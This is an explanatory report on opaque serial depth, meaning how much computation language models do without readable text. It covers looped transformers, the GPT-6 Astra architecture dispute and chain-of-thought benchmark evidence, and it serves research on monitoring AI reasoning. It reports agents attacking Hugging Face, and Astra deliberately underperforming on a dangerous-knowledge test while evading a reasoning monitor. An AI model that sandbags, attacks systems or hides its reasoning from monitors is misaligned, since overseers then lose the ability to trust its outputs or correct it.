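Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user judge which points to mark as readable, and the result depends heavily on that choice. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text, or considering what training optimised the text for, since training that rewards correct answers can lead a model to use words in unusual ways.

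Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose stricter rules that a developer can apply before training a model. Tokens count as readable if they got their meaning from pretraining on material that people understand, if the model can output only such tokens at that point, and if nobody has modified the model to treat them as another kind of data. Without the last rule, a developer could train a model to convert its hidden vectors into text and back at every step, and the text would be a code for the vectors. Tokens also don't count as readable if training treats them as continuous quantities and adjusts them to be more useful to later layers.

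These rules concern where the tokens came from and don't require anyone to understand the reasoning. If ordinary reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into gibberish, its tokens still count as readable, and so would a "96" that a model had learned to read back as 86. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can tell before training whether the text will stay legible. Their measure therefore limits how much a model can compute without writing tokens, but it doesn't guarantee that people can interpret the tokens it writes.

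Even readable tokens may not explain the reasoning. Text diffusion models write a whole passage at once and revise it over several steps. Both papers count the intermediate drafts as readable if only tokens pass from one draft to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next as 7, a reader knows that the model changed its answer but not why.

The papers disagree about whether a model's steps are readable when it feeds back a blend of possible tokens, such as mostly "86" with some "87". Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the blends readable because they still consist of known tokens and the training is unchanged, while Sheffield and colleagues consider them opaque because the model never encountered such blends in pretraining. If a model takes 1,000 steps of this kind, its opaque serial depth is one forward pass by Brown-Cohen's standard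 and 1,000 by Sheffield's.

### A rule of thumb for transformers

Sheffield and colleagues also use more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and limit the circuit to $10^{26}$ of them. With these gates, the bound for Gemma 3 1B falls from 4,490 to 1,954. Gemma's hidden states contain 16-bit numbers, so two fit on each wire and a gate can take four as input. A single gate can also do several operations in a row, such as multiplying by fixed weights, adding and applying a ReLU. The model is the same, so the difference comes entirely from the method of counting, and figures from the two papers shouldn't be compared directly. For models with secret architectures, Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both calculated the same way.

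For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\bigr)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width (how many numbers a hidden state contains) and $S$ the number of tokens in the sequence. Most of this is again addition. Each layer performs three sums over the hidden state in succession and one over the feed-forward part, which the formula assumes is four times as wide. These give $4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + 2$ rounds. Attention adds $\lceil \log_2 S \rceil$ rounds for a sum over the sequence and seven for sums over blocks of about 128 numbers. The remaining eight cover everything else.

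Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a sequence of 131,072 tokens. Since $8{,}192 = 2^{13}$ and $131{,}072 = 2^{17}$, the formula gives

$$60 \times (4 \times 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 \times 86 = 5{,}160.$$

Doubling the length of the sequence adds only 60, and doubling the width adds 240. Doubling the number of layers doubles the total.

Sheffield and colleagues find no open-weight chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000. Depth in such models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters per token. If this trend continues and training budgets keep growing as they have, depth would double only every three to four years.

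The measure can also be misleading for a particular model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a normalisation procedure many times in each of its 61 layers, which adds 12,200 to its depth. Each repetition processes only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't do sophisticated reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and suggest that a better version might weight a path by the amount of computation along it.

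### Designs that let depth grow faster

In a standard transformer, hidden information can move only to higher layers and later positions, but other designs open up additional routes.

| Design | Where hidden information can go | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Up through the layers once | $L(\log S + \log d)$ |
| Recurrent network | Up a layer, or along to the next position | $(L + S)\log d$ |
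| Looped transformer, $k$ loops of the whole stack | Up through the layers $k$ times | $k$ times one forward pass |
| Latent reasoning model, $m$ steps | From the top layer back to the bottom, $m$ times | $m$ times one forward pass |
| Full-bandwidth transformer, $m$ written tokens | From the top layer back to the bottom, at every token | $m$ times one forward pass |

A recurrent network updates a hidden vector as it moves along the sequence. Its depth grows with the sum of layers and positions, because a path can go up through at most $L$ layers and along at most $S$ positions. In a latent reasoning model, the path returns to the bottom layer after every step, so depth grows with the product of layers and steps. With 60 layers and 1,000 positions, a path through the recurrent network has about 1,060 moves, while 1,000 latent steps run through 60,000 layers in a row. The example model has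 a depth of 5,160 per forward pass, so 1,000 latent steps would give it a depth of more than five million.

Some modern recurrent designs are shallower than they look. Mamba, for example, normally processes tokens one after another, but an equivalent parallel calculation increases depth only logarithmically. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count Mamba models as only moderately deeper than comparable transformers. They conclude much the same about Kimi-K3, an open-weight model whose related design increases depth somewhat more.

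The full-bandwidth transformer, which researchers introduced in August 2026, mixes the previous token's final hidden state with the newly written token and feeds the result into the bottom layer (Raschka, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*). A user would still see a normal chain of thought. But if the model wrote "86" while its scores were split between 86 and 87, the bottom layer could receive the split as well as the token. Computation could also continue from token to token without depending on the text, so the sequential depth grows with every token. This hidden route doesn't automatically replace writing. In a one-billion-parameter model, it shortened the written reasoning on maths problems without loss of accuracy, but the shortening disappeared after the developers trained the model to follow instructions.

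If a model stores hidden vectors in memory, reads them back in later conversations and writes new ones, each conversation can extend the same computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the number of layers, the width and the sequence length then no longer limit opaque serial depth.

### Looped transformers

*The Specter Of Neuralese*, a 2026 essay on hidden reasoning, gives the example of a looped transformer with four layers, in which the middle two run three times. The data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the model has a depth of eight layers but stores the weights of only four.

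Looping a model's layers saves memory more than computation. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model released in July 2026, runs the same 22 layers twice, which according to Raschka takes about as much computation as running 44 separate layers. Raschka also cites experiments from 2025 in which looping improved performance on multi-step maths but left the amount of memorised information almost unchanged. For the Tesla question, looping could give the model time to find element 86 after working out Tesla's age at death, but it wouldn't help if the model had never learned when he died.

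Counting loops gives the right depth only if each loop has its own key-value cache, the store of results from earlier positions. Normally each loop does, so the first loop at a new position reads only what the first loop produced at earlier positions, and hidden information never moves back to an earlier loop. But separate caches take a lot of memory. The 2025 paper that introduced Huginn, an experimental looped model, also proposes a version in which several loops share a cache.

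Suppose a model runs eight loops per token but has storage for the results of only four. The fifth loop overwrites what the first one stored. At the next position, the first loop reads the fifth loop's results and builds on them, and its own fifth loop stores the outcome for the position after that. Each new position can therefore extend the hidden chain by four loops, even though no token gets more than eight. The written tokens don't need to carry any of this information and could even be filler. Sheffield and colleagues agree that depth in this version would grow in proportion to the number of tokens. Sharing storage may reduce quality, though. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing stored results between their model's two passes, which halved the memory needed, but the model performed worse and they released the version with separate storage.

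### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used a looped design. According to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026), The Information described OpenAI's use of the technique as limited and expected Astra's chain of thought to remain legible. The report alarmed some safety researchers, because investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July.

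Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not mention loops. Raschka quotes the statement and considers looping highly likely, but found no official confirmation by 9 September and points out that an ordinary transformer with more layers would also fit the statement. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, nevertheless presents the looped design as fact, and reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Kahn also writes that the final answer is the only text a looped model produces. This is wrong, because a looped model writes a token after each set of loops and can write a chain of thought like any other model. Raschka also says in a shorter note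 that reusing layers doesn't in itself suppress written reasoning.

Pachocki's statement gives depth only relative to GPT-4's, and OpenAI has never disclosed how many layers GPT-4 has. It also doesn't specify whether the depth is for one token or a whole answer, and it would settle the question of shared storage only if it meant a whole answer. GPT-4 may also not be the most relevant comparison. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's later models may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or even somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could have two or three times the depth of its immediate predecessors. At the growth rate they project for standard transformers, doubling the depth would take more than three years.

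There is better evidence that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, because OpenAI says so in its system card, the safety report published with the model. The cause is unclear. Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a plausible contributor. Raschka attributes the change mainly to shorter reasoning, which he expects from any more capable model. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, yet few people worry that Sol is much harder to interpret. This comparison is a good reason not to single out loops, but it doesn't show that shorter reasoning is harmless, since Sol may also be doing more of its computation in hidden states. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

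Many critics were mainly concerned about what OpenAI could do next. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, pointed out that Pachocki's statement would be true of a model with an adjustable loop count that OpenAI had set low for now. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 essay about *The Information*'s report and the reactions to it, quotes Greenblatt's questions. He asked whether OpenAI could get better results by running Astra at much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether Astra's hidden reasoning was already better than the trend would predict. He also asked whether the design would make it natural to increase depth massively in future models. He would be much less concerned if extra loops brought little benefit.

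Research on small models has so far given mixed results on whether more loops help. Huginn was trained with a randomly varying number of loops and can run with as many as 64. Its scores on a test of everyday common sense levelled off after about eight loops, but its scores on maths and coding problems kept improving with more. Nanbeige's developers found that using more than two loops brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. The largest looped model in the same essay's survey of the research, written by Anthropic's Claude Fable, has 20 billion parameters and also uses two loops. Nobody outside the companies knows whether these results apply to a model of Astra's size.

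Looping a 32-layer model twice gives it the same depth as 64 separate layers, so there is no obvious reason for more concern. But developers have to run all the separate layers throughout training and can't add more when they use the model. With loops, they could save computation by training with only a few and increase the number later, which would make very deep models more likely if the extra loops worked well. Each extra loop would still use computation that could have gone towards writing more tokens.

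There is no accepted threshold for how much serial computation a model can do between readable tokens, and any threshold needs a rule for counting operations. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, has proposed that a model still reasons primarily in text if it can't perform more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through readable tokens. He estimates that a forward pass of the 96-layer GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, or roughly four per layer. By that count, the 60-layer model above would use about 250 per pass and could loop 400 times before reaching the threshold. By Sheffield and colleagues' count, it uses 5,160 per pass and could loop only 19 times.

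Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, doubts that such generous limits offer any protection. The circuit complexity experts he consulted have so far told him that a bound on depth is useful only if it is very low, and he calls a bound in the hundreds fake. He might be right, because combining a billion swaps in pairs takes only thirty rounds, as in the swap problem, so a wide enough circuit can do a lot of apparently sequential work at modest depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* takes Irving to be counting layers. If so, ordinary models with 100 or more layers may already be too deep for their depth alone to offer much reassurance.

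## On which tasks does writing out the steps raise accuracy?

Most evidence on whether a task needs written steps comes from giving a model the same questions with and without a chain of thought. If it gets 50% right without one and 80% with one, the gain is 30 percentage points. The theory of serial depth suggests that gains should be largest on tasks with many steps that each depend on earlier ones, and this is broadly true. But gains can have several causes, and only some involve moving computation from the forward pass into the written steps.

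### What a gain can consist of

In an invented example, a model gets 50 of 100 questions like the Tesla one right when it answers immediately and 80 when it writes out its reasoning first. The scoring program checks only the first word of each direct answer, so it marks "The element is radon" wrong. Checking the whole answer raises the direct score to 58. The prompt for written reasoning also included an instruction to be careful, and adding that instruction to the direct prompt raises the score to 65. Putting filler tokens before the answer raises it to 71. Only nine of the 30 points then depend on what the model wrote. Even in those nine cases, the model may have written other facts about Tesla that helped it recall his age, without ever writing the number 86.

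A gain in accuracy is also a net figure, since a model may solve some questions only with written reasoning and others only without it. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tests hybrid models, which can reason in writing or answer immediately with the same weights, on questions about what one character believes that another believes. At the hardest level, one model solved 49 questions only with reasoning and 39 only without it. The net gain was ten questions, but the outcome changed on 88, with some of those changes probably due to chance variation between runs.

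A model tested without chain of thought (CoT) may still reason in writing. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) examines a hybrid model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off. On competition mathematics, its answers were 2.7 times as long as those of a similar model with no reasoning mode, and they still contained signs of reflection. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, forced models to leave their reasoning section empty. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 80.9% to 25.9%, but that of a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 went from 64.9% to 65.5%. The small model probably wrote its working in the answer instead, in which case its score doesn't show that it can do without written steps.

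### The position in 2024

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, surveyed the field when most chains of thought still came from prompting. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 1,218 comparisons between chains of thought and direct answers, in 110 of the papers. The average gain from a chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, models averaged 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

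Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, but were close to zero on common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. This split depends partly on what the model wrote, but it still links the gain to calculation.

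Sprague and colleagues also separated planning from execution. They had models translate each problem into a Python program or a set of logical formulas. The models then stated the answer immediately, worked through the plan in writing, or passed the plan to ordinary software. On many datasets, having a plan accounted for little of the gain. Models did much better when they also wrote out the intermediate values, and software usually did better still. This is fairly good evidence of offloading, because the model had already written the plan whether or not it went on to write out the working. But writing out the working also gave the model more forward passes, and Sprague and colleagues say a truly fair comparison would match the amount of computation.

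### Recalling facts

Newer work has revised earlier conclusions most for factual questions. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in three hybrid models without web search. Reasoning raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 20.6% to 27.9% on a set of obscure questions and from 45.7% to 56.9% on simple questions built from templates. About 90% of the obscure questions needed only one fact, and reasoning showed no sign of helping more on the complex ones. Its advantage often grew when the models gave up to 100 answers to each question and a single correct one counted as solving it. Reasoning therefore produced answers that the models almost never gave without it.

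The reasoning text rarely contained a derivation, but it often listed related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the same model with reasoning off. The model did better than with meaningless text of similar length. In one case, it could name the tenth king of Nepal once it had the first nine. The list helped produce the answer, although none of its entries was a step in a calculation. But meaningless text alone produced most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy.

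A model can also fail because it never stored the fact. To separate this from failure to recall a stored fact, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, gave 13 models the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether, without reasoning, they could supply the fact that came next. They then asked four questions about each of 2,150 facts, two in the order of the original text and two reversed. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they couldn't reliably answer all four questions on 26–34% of them. With reasoning, this fell to 11–12%. Models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts that they hadn't stored.

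Reasoning helped more with rare facts and reversed questions. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on the others. But in multiple-choice tests without reasoning, reversed questions were no harder than the others. Sprague and colleagues may have found so little benefit outside mathematics and logic partly because many of their tests were multiple choice, which meant the right answer was among the options shown.

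It also complicates the Tesla question. If most training texts name radon before giving its atomic number, "Which element has atomic number 86?" is a reversed question. Writing out the steps might help a model answer it even if the model can easily pass 86 from one lookup to the next.

Writing out the steps raises accuracy much less for recall than for calculation. In Ma and Hewitt's tests, reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by 15 points on trivia and 55 on MATH. Training the model with rewards for correct trivia answers then raised its trivia score from 60.1% to 70.0%, while the average length of its reasoning grew only from 94 tokens to 107. The trained model often gave the right answer earlier in its reasoning, so the improvement doesn't seem to have come from more steps.

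Reasoning helps with only some of the questions that require no calculation. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models predicted how individual people had answered a survey, and reasoning changed their accuracy by at most two points while making each prediction 3 to 21 times slower. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts and finds that the reasoning models do better on tasks that need extended reasoning but not on pattern matching.

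### A test of the serial-depth explanation

In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tried to connect these gains to complexity theory. Kurtulush tested three models without a built-in reasoning mode on five benchmarks, with up to 800 questions from each. In the condition without a chain of thought, Kurtulush prompted the models to answer directly and capped the length of their output. With a chain of thought, the cap was always 2,048 tokens. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and HumanEval consists of tasks that require writing short Python functions.

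| Benchmark | Class assigned | No-CoT cap (tokens) | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | P-complete | 32 | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | P-complete | 64 | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | TC0 | 32 | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | TC0 | 32 | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | L | 256 | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

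The arrows run from accuracy (%) without a chain of thought to accuracy with one. Written reasoning added 54 to 68 points in mathematics and at most 4.6 points on the multiple-choice tests. Kurtulush had expected it to lower accuracy on those tests, and an early draft reported that it did. But the scoring program had taken the first capital letter from A to D in each response as the answer, so it recorded A whenever a chain of thought listed the options. The drop in accuracy disappeared when Kurtulush corrected the program.

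The class labels explain less than they appear to, because complexity classes concern inputs of unlimited length and a benchmark is a fixed list of questions. P-complete problems are the hardest in P, but GSM8K problems take only two to eight steps of school arithmetic. Addition and multiplication are in TC0, and eight such steps in a row still take only constant depth. On a strict reading, these calculations therefore belong in TC0 too, along with the supposedly shallow tests. Kurtulush concedes that the theorem behind the study applies only to prompts of more than $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens and treats it as motivation.

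The labels also failed a check. Kurtulush matched each benchmark to a type of computation, such as following a chain of pointers, and then asked another language model to classify individual questions. The model's classifications matched the benchmark's label on 96% of GSM8K questions but only 4.3% of HumanEval and 1.5% of ARC-Challenge. Kurtulush replies that the depth classes matter more than the types. But the reported correlation of 0.66 between depth and gain uses only two levels of depth, with HumanEval counted as deep, so it mostly reflects the difference between mathematics and multiple choice.

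Comparing questions within a benchmark is more informative. On GSM8K, Qwen-2.5-32B's direct accuracy was about 54% on problems with up to three calculation steps, 18% with four to six, and 7% with seven or more (only 14 problems). With a chain of thought, it stayed above 91% in all three groups. On MATH, direct accuracy fell similarly, from 45.5% to 15.4%, as the number of equations, a rough measure of depth, increased. Problems with more steps may also be harder in other ways, but written reasoning would then have to remove those difficulties too. The HumanEval figures are not evidence for the pattern because they average 15.9%, the score from before Kurtulush corrected a second scoring error that had rejected working code. The corrected score is 62.2%.

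To rule out memorised answers, Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K test with the names and numbers changed. The gains were still 60 to 65 points.

A model capped at 32 tokens can still run 32 forward passes, and "12 × 4 = 48, 48 − 6 = 42" fits easily within that limit. If a model starts by explaining, a cap may also cut it off before it reaches the answer. Kurtulush points out that 32 tokens were enough for high scores on multiple-choice tests, but a model may be more inclined to show its working on an arithmetic problem. The study also can't separate the effect of the written content from that of the extra computation. Kurtulush considers the two inherently entangled, but a filler condition like the one in Gekhman and colleagues' study can give a model the extra passes without the content.

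HumanEval is the only benchmark where written reasoning clearly hurt accuracy, lowering Qwen-2.5-7B's score by 28.7 points. Kurtulush does not explain the drop. Since 256 tokens allow plenty of intermediate steps, the benchmark really compares writing code immediately with explaining it first. Oddly, the 7B model also beat the 32B model by 12 points when both wrote code directly, so formatting may still be affecting these scores.

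### Starting the reasoning from inside the model

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), a different team from the He and colleagues who trained transformers on rearrangements, obtained similar gains without asking for reasoning. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features whose activity at the first generated token differed most between direct and chain-of-thought prompts, then kept those that improved accuracy when boosted. During testing, they boosted these features at one layer, for the first generated token only, while the prompt still asked for a direct answer.

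| Model | Features boosted | Direct | Direct, boosted | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 46.7% (12 tokens) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5 | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10 | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

These are GSM8K scores, with the average output length in brackets. He and colleagues accurately describe the result as reasoning without explicit chain-of-thought prompting, but the boosted models still wrote out a chain of thought. Their outputs were several times longer than direct answers, and the paper describes coherent multi-step reasoning in the text. For one problem, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely first tokens had been a dollar sign and numbers such as 16, and boosting the feature made "Let" the most likely. The intervention therefore shows that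 a small internal change can make a model start writing its reasoning. Testing whether the feature also improves hidden computation would require boosting it while still making the model answer immediately.

The feature seems to respond to more than wordiness. When Llama-3.1-8B was told to restate the problem using words like "First" and "Next" but not to calculate anything, the feature was less active than under the direct prompt. In Qwen3-4B, suppressing 25 such features throughout a chain of thought cut accuracy on GSM8K from 61.1% to 12.1%, though the outputs were just as long. The features may contribute to the reasoning, or suppressing so many for so long may have damaged the model.

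Llama-3.3-70B needed only 53 tokens on average to do most of what it could do with 268, which is another reason to doubt Kurtulush's caps. The lengths also suggest a problem with He and colleagues' comparison. On GPQA, a set of graduate science questions with four options each, three of the six models wrote chains of thought that averaged between 495 and 510 tokens, and they scored below 20%, worse than guessing. A limit of about 512 tokens probably cut many of these chains off. When the team let a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 write more than 3,500 tokens on average, a chain of thought raised its score from 34.3% to 42.9%. The same limit may have lowered some of the GSM8K scores that make the boosted models look so good by comparison.

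### The evidence for each operation

Benchmarks mix several operations, so the evidence about any single operation is less complete than the scores suggest. *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026) uses five small tasks that combine state tracking with recall to compare models trained to reason with models trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning models consistently did better, often by large margins, but the difference in training may explain part of the gap.

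The evidence on comparison comes from character-level tasks in *SyntaxBench* (2026), such as deciding whether a string is a palindrome. Many of the scores on these tasks were already near the maximum. The clearest case for search is a puzzle tested by He and colleagues, in which the model must find the order of three objects from a few clues. The puzzle requires very little searching because there are only six possible orders.

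*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examines how four hybrid models evaluate sources, some of which contain impossible statistics. The models may not have checked the numbers at all, in which case the result is weak evidence about whether written steps would help a model that did try to check them.

| Operation | Effect of written reasoning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Moderate gains on open questions, largest for rare and reversed facts | Calderon and colleagues: recovered 40–65% of stored facts that reasoning models couldn't recall directly. Gekhman and colleagues: gains of 7 and 11 points for Gemini-2.5-Flash |
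| Comparison | None, or a loss | *SyntaxBench*: lower accuracy on palindromes for Qwen3.6-27B, almost no change on character-level tasks for Gemma4-31B |
| Arithmetic | Very large gains, which grow with the number of steps | Kurtulush: 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and MATH. Sprague and colleagues: most of the gain came from execution |
| State tracking | Large gains | *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs*: consistent advantage for reasoning models. Small transformers trained on rearrangements of five objects also needed written steps for long lists |
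| Search | Gains in most models, on a very small search | He and colleagues: five of six models improved at ordering three objects, one of them from 50.8% to 77.2% |
| Checking | No gain on the one task tested | *Trust, but Don't Verify*: scores for sources with impossible and valid statistics within 0.03 of each other, with or without reasoning |

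## What can current models answer with no written reasoning?

On GSM8K, the best of the three models that Kurtulush tested solved about 40% of school maths problems when it had to answer directly and 94% when it could write out its working. In September 2026, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 1,205 new problems of the same kind and told it to answer immediately. It got 97% right, so written reasoning could raise its score by at most three percentage points. The reliability of such a result depends on the evidence that the model wrote nothing before it answered.

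### Keeping a model from writing

The simplest way to create a no-CoT condition is to tell the model to answer without reasoning. Subramani, who published an informal study of Astra on the forum LessWrong that September, told the model not to "reason, deliberate, or work anything out" and to give the answer as its very first token, then asked in a second message for exactly one word. A model may not follow such instructions, or it may follow them only nominally and put its working in the answer, as Qwen3-8B did with its reasoning mode off.

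Some developers let users switch reasoning off. OpenAI can switch it off in Astra internally, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company has no current plans to offer users that setting. Willison, a software developer who reviews new models, also notes that Astra doesn't support it. Outside testers therefore have to instruct Astra to answer without reasoning, even when they can switch reasoning off in the models they compare it with.

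With open-weight models and some commercial ones, the tester can write the beginning of the response, which is called prefilling. The tester might supply an empty reasoning section followed by "The answer is" for the model to continue. But the model can still reason in the text it writes after that, as the small distilled model in Ma and Hewitt's tests probably did after its empty reasoning section. Prefilling may also understate what a model can do without written reasoning, because a model that always reasoned first in training has little practice at continuing from an empty section.

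A tight enough limit on output length can close this gap. Kurtulush's limit of 32 tokens left room for several lines of arithmetic. A one-token limit rules out written steps, but it restricts the test to questions with one-token answers. Many names take two or more tokens, and each extra token gives the model another forward pass. If a tokeniser splits "radon" into "rad" and "on", the first pass only has to narrow the answer down to radon or radium, and the second can choose between them. A long number gives the model more passes, so it can write the first digits before it has worked out the last.

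Commercial developers often hide the reasoning text, so testers check how many reasoning tokens the developer's interface reports. Subramani got a count of zero on every sample. Testers have to trust the developer's count, which covers only the separate reasoning section and leaves out any reasoning written in the answer or in tool calls, the commands that a model sends to other software. It also leaves out extra loops through the layers, because they produce no tokens. OpenAI reports that Astra's gains extend to tasks that leave no room to write the reasoning elsewhere, such as those that require an immediate number.

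Subramani also points out that Astra got some of the hardest questions wrong. This is indirect evidence that the model wasn't secretly writing out its reasoning, since it would probably have got them right if it had been.

These checks guard against scores that are too high. A score can also be too low because the model refuses the task, misunderstands the format or underperforms on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. Astra was following instructions, but its ability to underperform on purpose means that a failure without written reasoning is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a success is.

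Some models are difficult to test. Subramani suspects it may be hard to stop Anthropic's Claude models from reasoning. The post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* used Subramani's instructions for a different test and reports that requests to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 were blocked. Comparisons with Astra have therefore relied mainly on OpenAI's earlier models.

### Using human time as a scale

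A score of 80% may be impressive on one test and poor on another. Researchers put different tests on one scale by estimating a time horizon. They find out how long each task takes a skilled person, record whether the model succeeds, and fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

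The usual choice is a logistic curve on a logarithmic scale of time. If $p(t)$ is the model's probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, then

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s(\ln t - \ln h)}} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^s}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $s$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 30 minutes and $s = 1$, the model solves 75% of ten-minute tasks and 25% of ninety-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon is only seven and a half minutes.

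The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measured no-CoT horizons on mathematics competition problems. OpenAI reports the results as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems in training (contamination). AISI also had little time for its tests.

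Human time is a poor measure of serial depth. A horizon of half an hour doesn't mean that one forward pass contains half an hour of human reasoning, because people spend much of that time on approaches that fail, on writing and on checking. A model may recognise the type of problem and recall a useful theorem, which takes fewer dependent steps than a person's search for one. Conversely, Subramani found questions that Astra often got wrong even though he estimated that people who knew the relevant facts could answer them in under two minutes.

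### A question that grows one hop at a time

Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, for 540 samples per model. He kept the answers out of his forum post so that future models wouldn't learn them in training.

Four of the prompts form a series. The shortest gives a city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model has to identify the inventor, count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Each longer version replaces the name in the question with a description, so the model first has to work out what the description refers to.

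| What the question names | Operations | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| A river, on which the city is the national capital farthest downstream | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Another city, through which that river is the longest to flow | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Albert Einstein, who was born in that other city | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

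The number of operations depends on how one divides the question, and Subramani suspects that the hop labels on his charts are one too low.

Astra's accuracy falls with every added hop, though the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance. The last hop lowers it by 42 points. Einstein's birthplace is probably the easiest fact in the chain to recall, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain this drop. The drop fits better with Astra having too few layers left for the remaining steps.

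Guessing could explain some of the correct answers. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, which leaves only seven likely elements. A model that ignored the chain and picked one of them at random would be right about 14% of the time. Astra's four correct answers out of 20 on the longest version aren't clearly better than this, so they don't show that it can complete six operations. On the shorter versions, it did far better than guessing would.

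The number of hops doesn't reliably predict difficulty. Another question asks for a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make a particular drink. Astra was right every time and Sol never. A second version replaces the drink's name with a description of the flag of the country it comes from, which adds two hops. Astra was still right every time, and Sol once in 20 attempts. This version takes five operations, as many as the version of the element question on which Astra scored 62%. One possible reason is that the country and the grain often appear together in text, so the model may get from one to the other without identifying the drink.

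Neither model solved a code-breaking puzzle in any of 20 attempts. The prompt gave one short phrase in code with its solution, and the models had to work out the rule and apply it to a new message.

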